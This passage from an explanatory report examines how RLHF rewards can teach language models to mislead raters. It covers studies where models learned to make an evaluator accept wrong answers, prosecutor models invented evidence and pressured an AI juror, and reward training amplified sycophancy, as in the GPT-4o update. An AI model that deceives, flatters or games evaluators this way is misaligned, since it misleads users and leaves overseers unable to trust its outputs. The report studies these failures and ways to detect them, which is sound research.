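If the rater approved convincing errors 90% of the time, slightly more often than correct answers, accuracy would rise to about 80% after two rounds of training, then fall to 61% after ten and 32% after twenty. This decline is one reason developers penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which has much the same effect as stopping after a few rounds.

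*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a training run in which the reward came from an AI evaluator's answers to questions about each of the model's solutions. Accuracy rose strongly at first. When the researchers kept training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. The run doesn't show that people are as easy to exploit as this evaluator.

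### Before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring how well human raters judged a model's answers to two tasks with known solutions, before and after the model was trained.

In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words, so few people could have read a whole one in that time. Wen and colleagues hired 45 raters and dropped those who did badly during practice, especially those who simply agreed with the model. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and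 $1.50 for a wrong one.

In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult programming problem. They could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model, based on Llama 2, separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's earlier judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' answers. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per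 program. The rule's results correlated with a human rater's judgements at 0.59, almost as strongly as two raters' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

| Task and source of reward | False alarms before | False alarms after | Raters' errors before | Raters' errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
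| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, a relative increase of at least 50% in each case. Raters' overall approval rate also rose, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, though the models' accuracy barely improved.

The 58.5% error rate is striking because raters had the passage in front of them and each question had only two possible answers. Tossing a coin would have made them wrong half the time. Wen and colleagues counted "I'm not sure" as rejecting the model's answer, but that doesn't by itself explain an error rate above 50%. If about half of the model's answers were wrong, rejecting answers at random would have been right about half the time.

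Greater leniency explains little of the rise in raters' error rate. Suppose half of the answers were correct, and raters stayed as good at telling right answers from wrong ones but became lenient enough for their false-alarm rate to reach 65%. They would also have accepted more correct answers, so their error rate would have risen only from 43% to about 44%. It rose much further, so they must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This calculation is rough because the false-alarm rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

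The raters did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Most raters, between 71% and 90% depending on the version, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few easily fooled people do not explain the result.

### How the answers became convincing

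Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had noticeable flaws. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. Trained models argued more consistently, and the evidence they invented was more relevant. One question was about what would happen if funders redirected money to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with quotations full of made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

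The trained model's programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, the small named parts that let a reader check a program piece by piece. They also had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters therefore relied more on tests, which training had prepared the model to pass. One wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests and left the rater certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the tests in the dataset.

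For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and false alarms increased much less. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning in general. On the passage questions, though, part of the difference may be due to poor arguments, because this training did not reward good ones and the weak arguments led many raters to choose "I'm not sure".

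Looking inside the model did not help either. Other researchers had built a detector that uses internal activity to identify, almost perfectly, when a model with a deliberately planted flaw is writing bad code. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on the model they had trained to write code, and it did little better than chance.

### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard form of RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the method was not standard. Neither reward model for the question-answering task had access to the passage. Their only inputs were the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could not check an answer against the text and could reward little except how plausible the argument sounded.

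The model in training didn't see much of the passage either. The code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that can't work out the right answer can still learn to defend a guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

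They then repaired one of the three versions, which used Chatbot Arena. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also told the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original version it had stayed around 50%.

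Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the 28% of answers that were still wrong. But the approval formula suggests that people would be better off even if those answers were much more convincing. If raters accepted 70% of correct answers both before and after training, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as in the original study, the share of approved answers that are correct would still rise from 59% to 72%.

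It is less clear how much of the original result came from the missing text. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They say reward hacking had already disappeared, because the model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. But if reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the model may still be learning to sound convincing, and only a test with human raters could show whether it is.

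For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have favoured dense, hard-to-read code. These findings weaken the programming result but do not overturn it, because they did not retrain the model. The programming experiment was already an indirect test of RLHF, because the reward came from two automatic tests chosen to imitate human raters.

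An earlier version of the critique, posted online in December 2025, includes a reply from the original researchers, who wrote that the reward models' flaws were intentional. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article, so a reward model that never sees the article is a fair imitation of them. They also pointed out that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They added that training software often shortens long texts, especially at companies with less computing power than the largest developers.

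This is a reasonable defence of a flawed reward model, but not of one with no access to the passage. The human raters in the study could search the passage for three minutes, and before training they judged about 57–59% of the answers correctly. A reward with even this much information gives a model some incentive to answer correctly. Hiding most of the passage from the model during training is harder to defend, because it has nothing to do with the limits of human raters.

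Experienced readers and programmers, with money at stake, accepted far more of the wrong answers after training than before. The critique doesn't challenge that result, but it casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that a model becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate if it can't find the right answer and its reward can't detect a wrong one. Ordinary training may sometimes meet both conditions. For example, a model may know almost nothing about a small town's history, and a rater may have no way to look it up.

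### Rewarding persuasion directly

Wen and colleagues trained models to earn approval, and persuasion was a side effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models specifically to persuade in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026). Small language models played the prosecutor in criminal cases tried at the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. The juror was another AI model, so the experiment did not test whether the speeches would persuade people. After each of three speeches, the juror gave a probability that it would convict, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the total rise in that probability. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence from the case.

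The researchers trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors. Against a stubborn juror, who started with a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after 100 training steps. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

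A model could earn the reward without being dishonest. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials and found that logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But so were false information, misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind, and these had some of the strongest associations. A reward that depends only on the change in belief can't favour honest tactics over the others.

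Wei and colleagues used the same model to play the juror and to audit the speeches. As an auditor, it could identify many of the inventions, but as a juror it still became more likely to convict. Somewhat similarly, the students called names from a list famous unless someone asked them where they had seen the names. However, the count excludes any invention that fooled the model in both roles.

Some of the inventions were unintentional. When the researchers asked the prosecutors about their own invented claims, they often accepted them as true, and they became worse at recognising such claims as training went on, even though the claims became more obvious. Extra training made them almost perfect at detecting invented claims, but they used about as many dishonest tactics as before. Penalising each tactic that the auditor flagged cut the number of dishonest or coercive tactics by more than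 half, but the prosecutors then gained much less in persuasiveness.

In RLHF, raters normally choose which answer is better and don't report how far it changed their minds, so the training rewards persuasion less directly. The difference is smaller when a rater can't check the answer and judges it by how convincing it seems.

### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also win approval by telling people that they are right. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy narrowly, as affirming a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They worked out when training on preferences makes this kind of sycophancy more common.

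In their analysis, ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pursues reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake earns reward a, and every answer that corrects it earns reward b. If the model agreed with a probability of p before training, afterwards it agrees with a probability of:

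p·e^(βa) / (p·e^(βa) + (1 − p)·e^(βb))

Suppose β is 1 and the model starts out agreeing with the mistake 30% of the time. If agreement earns one point more than correction, the rate rises to 54%. If it earns one point less, the rate falls to 14%. If the model starts out agreeing only 1% of the time, the same one-point advantage for agreement raises the rate to only 2.7%.

Rewards normally vary among agreeable answers and among corrections, so the more strongly a model is trained, the more the result depends on the highest-scoring answers. A few agreeable answers with very high rewards can make sycophancy more common even if corrections score better on average. Using a reward model to pick the best of many answers has a similar effect, so it can do harm in cases where sampling answers until a rater approves one would not.

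The difference in reward comes from raters' preferences, and one excellent correction can outweigh many weak preferences for agreement if raters recognise how good it is. Suppose raters compare one agreeable answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeable answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is far better, only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeable answer scores 0.4 points above each of the nine and 4.6 points below the tenth. The corrections therefore score slightly higher on average, even though the agreeable answer usually wins.

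Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections had the higher average reward on most questions, but the agreeable answers did on roughly 30–40%. The researchers then had several new answers generated for each question and picked the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeable answers had scored higher on average and reduced it on the others.

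The researchers told the model to agree or to correct, so the answers may differ from what a model would write without such instructions. The result also concerns reward models, which may have learned to favour agreement in ways that raters would not endorse. But Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preferences, which found that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

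They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with a one-point advantage for agreement, a one-point penalty would hold sycophancy at 30%. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. However, the method requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

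Shapira and colleagues also suspect that people are worse judges of answers to their own questions. A user who believes something false may favour an answer that agrees with them, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. They did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to treat feedback from users and from paid raters as different kinds of evidence. The Chatbot Arena comparisons that Wen and colleagues used would also count as user feedback under this distinction.

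### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a released product also involved users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

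In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

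This is good evidence that the problem can arise in practice, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has produced misleading models in real products, but they distinguish it from training on the judgements of paid raters. Someone who presses thumbs-up is usually judging one answer to their own question, without instructions and perhaps while upset, whereas a paid rater typically follows written guidelines to compare two answers to somebody else's question. Paid raters can still favour an assertive tone, but they have less reason to want the user to be right.

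The evidence before the release was mixed. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers, who knew its guidelines for the model's behaviour well, said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had noticed a problem before they could say what it was, and before the company's measurements showed it.

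## Which tasks let raters pick the better answer?

People who tried the new GPT-4o could tell whether they enjoyed an answer, but they were in a poor position to judge what weeks of flattery would do to them. How well a rater chooses depends on what the task asks them to judge, as well as on their skill and care. Five properties of a task seem to predict whether raters will pick the better answer:

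1. A short, decisive check exists.
2. The rater knows the facts that the check needs.
3. The likely wrong answers look different from the right ones.
4. The answer's quality lies in the text, not in what happens later when someone acts on it.
5. The rater has to confirm that something is present, not that no flaw exists.

These are inferences from separate experiments, most of which had other aims. None varied all five properties, and the evidence is better for some properties than for others.

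Part of the evidence that raters judge answers better when the check is short comes from Zhou and colleagues' study of easy and hard questions, in which people caught wrong solutions to anagrams more reliably than wrong answers about cities. Wei's conditions for verifiability also begin with a short check.

Kruger and Dunning's logic lesson is the best evidence that knowledge matters, because it made the weakest students good judges of their own answers. Laughlin and Ellis's definition of a demonstrable solution similarly requires that people who can't solve a problem know enough to recognise a correct answer. But the Moses illusion shows that people can miss an error even when they know enough to spot it.

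Memory research gives the clearest evidence about how much it matters whether wrong answers look wrong. Roediger and McDermott's students easily rejected unrelated words, but in the same test they could hardly tell related words that had been left out of the lists from words they had heard. The study of models that learned to mislead raters is closer to RLHF, and there too people did worse once the wrong answers had become more coherent. Whether wrong answers look wrong depends on the model as well as the task, so training can make them harder to recognise.

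There is less evidence on later consequences, and it comes mainly from NeurIPS, where review scores did not predict how often accepted papers were cited.

The case for the last property is mostly logical, as the invoice website illustrated. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed much more about whether an answer was a refusal than about whether it contained a factual error. But a refusal is also easier to see, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this property from the effect of how visible errors are.

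The properties interact. A rater who carries out a decisive check can reject a wrong answer even if it looks right, so appearance matters mainly when no check exists or the rater skips it. The table applies the properties to a typical rater with a few minutes per answer, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Task | Short check | Rater knows enough | Errors look wrong | Quality is in the text | Confirms presence | Predicted judgement |
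| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short puzzles | Yes | Usually | Often not | Yes | Yes | Good, if the rater does the check |
| Familiar facts | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Good, except for near misses |
| Unfamiliar facts | Only by looking them up | No | No | Yes | Yes | Poor without a source |
| Summaries of unread documents | No | No | No | Yes | No | Good on clarity, poor on accuracy |
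| Code with tests | Yes | Usually | When a test fails | Mostly | For tested behaviour | Good on what the tests cover |
| Code without tests | No | Partly | Often not | Mostly | No | Poor |
| Long proofs, read by people | No | Experts only | Often not | Yes | No | Poor |
| Long proofs, checked by computer | Yes | Experts only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good, if the formal statement is right |
| Research proposals | No | Partly | No | No | No | Poor |
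| Prose or poetry | No | Depends on the standard | If clumsy | Yes | Yes | Good on what the reader likes |

Raters struggle to pick the better summary because an accurate one must invent nothing and leave out nothing important. A rater who hasn't read the document can't check for either flaw.

The properties come partly from experiments on puzzles, facts and code, so the rows on those tasks are not independent tests. Research proposals, creative writing and computer-checked proofs are fairer tests.

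### Research ideas before and after the work

A research proposal is an extreme case, since its main claim is about an experiment that nobody has run. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to run such experiments. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from either a human expert or a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about the results. Expert reviewers scored the ideas as proposals and later as finished projects, without knowing which came from AI.

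| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Reviewers initially expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ones. After the projects were finished, reviewers scored the AI ideas 0.7 points lower. With so few projects, this final gap could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores. The early scores therefore consistently erred in favour of the AI ideas, and a reward model would learn this kind of error.

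The average score for the human ideas stayed at 4.8, but this does not show that the reviewers judged those ideas well. Among the 19 human ideas, the correlation between early and late effectiveness scores was 0.02, so the proposals that reviewers expected to work were hardly more likely to do so. For the 24 AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17. These estimates are imprecise, and each score averages only a few reviewers' ratings, which lowers any correlation. The study could have missed a moderate relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

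Not all of the fall was the reviewers' mistake. Six of the AI ideas included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced these with automatic ones to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited about the native speakers, and another later criticised the project for lacking them. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly further than human ones. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which a reviewer could have discovered in advance only by looking for it.

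RLHF raters choose between answers instead of scoring them, but researchers seem to find choosing hard too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked experts which had performed better. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per prediction, and most had published on the topic. The majority choice was right for 48.9% of the pairs, which is about chance. Experts often went wrong when the worse idea had the more complicated mathematics. However, the researchers chose difficult pairs, and the sample was small enough that the experts' true accuracy could be as high as about 60%.

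Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between NeurIPS committees. The 75% figure is much weaker than it sounds, because each expert's own vote helps to form the majority. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

Safety research is harder still to test, because much of it concerns AI systems that don't exist yet. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The resulting benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI models) has 92 pairs of proposals, and the correct answer for each pair is the one a single researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while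 the best AI model matched them 60% of the time.

The 77% estimate is for pairs that were heavily selected. When researchers first scored proposals on their own, two of them agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps only judgements of this kind, and only where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differ by at least two points out of five. The estimate is also a little indirect, because it often combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

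Agreement does limit how accurate the researchers can have been. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability q and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability A = q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives:

q = ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

An agreement of 53% then corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, and 77% corresponds to 87%. Both accuracy figures are too high if the researchers share biases. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences, not results. Their own benchmark scores people and models on experiments that a second AI model runs, but they chose tasks with quick feedback, which isn't available for a proposal about future AI systems.

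Transcripts of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In the largest category, 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts nobody yet knew, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time would probably reduce the misreadings, but researchers still wouldn't know how an experiment would turn out.

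### When taste is the standard

Everything that makes a poem good is on the page, so readers who know what counts as good should be able to judge it without waiting for later results.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, compared poems by famous poets with poems by ChatGPT, using the now outdated GPT-3.5. When non-expert readers were asked which poems were human, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, according to Nature Asia, and those who weren't told who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* reports the researchers' best guess at the reason, which is that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand. If so, fluency affected judgements of beauty much as it affects judgements of truth.

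Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). He could be right even though readers preferred the poems, because many people enjoy banal poetry. If he is right, the readers' preference is a poor guide to how well a poem is made.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and lay readers. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. The readers were 28 writers with MFA training, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They chose the better of two passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. In a second round, the AI passages came from versions of ChatGPT trained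 on the complete works of the author being imitated.

The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage. The figures for ordinary AI are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Ordinary AI chosen | AI trained on the author chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MFA writers, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |
| MFA writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
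| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The question about style comes closer to having a correct answer, and raters need to know the author's work to judge it. General readers were evenly split between the human imitations and those by ordinary AI, as one would expect if many had never read the author. The MFA writers clearly preferred the human imitations. This fits the prediction that raters need to know the facts a judgement depends on.

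On quality, the MFA writers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.41 for ordinary AI and 0.67 for the specially trained models, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 for general readers. The safety researchers' first judgements would score about 0.06. Experts can agree on quality without a decisive check, but it seems to help if what they are judging is already in the text.

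Whether the general readers were mistaken about quality depends on the standard. Those who enjoyed the AI passage chose correctly if a good passage is one the reader enjoys, but most general readers chose wrongly about ordinary AI writing if the standard is what trained writers admire. Trained writers are not a neutral standard, because they were comparing their colleagues' work with a machine's, and some may have recognised patterns typical of AI writing and marked passages down for them. Passages that were easier for software to detect as AI did worse with the MFA writers, and clichés explained only about a sixth of this effect. But the same writers preferred AI passages when the models no longer produced those patterns, so they weren't simply loyal to human work.

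A preference can also rest on a false belief. In the poetry experiment, people who thought AI had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had written it. A reader who dislikes a poem only because they wrongly think a machine wrote it has made a mistake, even by their own standard. A reader may also enjoy a clever phrase once but be tired of it by the tenth answer, and a single comparison won't show that.

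The person who asked for a birthday poem is probably the best judge of it. But a developer who trains one model on everyone's choices is combining the preferences of general readers, who agree with one another little. When 57% of them prefer one passage, a large minority prefers the other, and the reward model learns mainly what the majority liked.

### A proof that nobody could read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every point where the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. It bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

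Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually by computer. Someone reading one line of Alpöge's proof per second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

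Yet the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities gave four reasons. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written programs had checked the proof, so a bug in any one of them was unlikely to matter. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is needed because a program will accept any theorem if its author has added an axiom that implies it.

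Computers can do everything on this list except judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, the computer would still have accepted a valid proof about the wrong function. People can make this judgement because the statement is short and formal proofs help them check the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes proofs that the function in Mathlib has properties mathematicians have long known, such as a value of π²/6 at 2. A wrongly defined function would probably lack at least one of these properties.

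The formal proof changed the task from checking 17 million lines for flaws to confirming that a short statement is the intended one. Only people who know both number theory and Lean can do this well, but there are enough of them.

Raters can still go wrong if they don't read the statement that the Lean code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard explained how to interpret such code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, Buzzard notes that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main result in Lean is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A reader who takes Lean code as a sign that the headline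 result is correct makes the same mistake as a rater who takes a list of references as a sign of accuracy.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written for people to read. Torres reports that readers using AI models had pointed out problems within hours. Finding none would have been only weak evidence that the draft was correct.

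Even for Alpöge's proof, the checks show only whether it is correct. They don't explain why the hypothesis is true, which is much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Judging such an explanation would be a different task, and raters would have to do it without a computer check.

### Cases that fit badly

The Linda puzzle has almost every feature that helps a rater, including a check that takes two sentences. Yet in the largest experiment, most people who started with a wrong answer kept it after reading a correct argument. The Stack Overflow programmers could run code but still overlooked many of ChatGPT's wrong answers. In both cases a check was available, but many people either didn't carry it out or didn't trust the result. The table is therefore a better guide to what raters can do on a task than to what they will do when hurried.

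Reviewers also did better on one task than the properties predict. Among papers that NeurIPS rejected, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations, even though citations come years after review. A weak paper may have faults that anyone can see in the text, such as a missing comparison, and that also limit its influence. If so, raters can partly predict influence from the text, at least for weak papers.

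Experts don't always overrate AI proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind on chance of success and least behind on presentation, so good presentation didn't hide what they saw as weak prospects. The reviewers of the prompting ideas had instead expected AI ideas to be more effective. Better AI writing can't explain this difference, but the comparison group might, because the human ideas in *IdeaTaste* had already become finished papers, which excludes many that failed.

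Results from language models are the hardest to reconcile with the fourth property. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. It then predicted the better method in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, and in 64% of the 45 pairs on which the experts had done no better than chance. The researchers checked that it wasn't just choosing the newer idea. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports the same 77% accuracy for a much smaller model after similar training. The experts must therefore have missed or misread clues about the results in the descriptions.

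The models were trained on thousands of examples with known outcomes, which the experts lacked. Without this training, GPT-4.1 did little better than chance. A researcher might see a few dozen projects through to the end in a career, and a contractor who compares chatbot answers seldom finds out whether a choice was right.

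## Can raters be helped to recognise what they would miss?

Raters who never find out about their mistakes might do better if another AI model pointed out problems while they worked. Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), and Christiano, in the discussion with Wentworth, both reasoned that this should help because confirming a bug is much easier than finding it.

Leike also recommended a way to measure the benefit. Researchers take a real answer, plant a flaw in a copy, and show people one version or the other, with or without help. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can count how often people find it. An audience member objected that people might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out.

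### Pointing out the flaw

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI had already tried something similar in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to list the flaws in short summaries, and showed some of them up to eight model-written criticisms of each summary, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The people who saw criticisms listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't and took only slightly longer, though most of the extra flaws were minor.

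Some of the summaries contained a flaw that a person had planted to mislead readers. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with help. The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid, and 71% of those made with help. But raters with help made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The model was also better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at writing a criticism that showed why. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A rater who is told only that a summary is flawed still has to find the flaw.

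In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write criticisms, on code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers could run the code, had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

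CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from its review and edited it, they covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 programs have a serious bug. A critic reports a real bug in 15 of them, and an imaginary bug in 16 of the 80 sound programs. A rater who believes every report will reject 31 programs, of which 15 (48%) are flawed. If the rater checks the reports and dismisses 12 of the 16 imaginary bugs, 15 of the 19 rejected programs (79%) will be flawed. Of the 69 programs in which the critic reported nothing, five (7%) still have a serious bug, compared with 20% of all the programs. A program is therefore less likely to be flawed if the critic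 reports nothing, but it still might be.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read the report lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second rater working without CriticGPT gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some contractors may have believed reports of problems that did not exist.

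Both experiments used models that are now obsolete. Newer critics probably find more flaws, but newer models also make subtler mistakes, so the old figures are a poor guide to how much raters would gain today. McAleese and colleagues assumed but did not test that ratings made with a critic's help would produce a better model. They warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the ratings.

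### When an explanation is wrong

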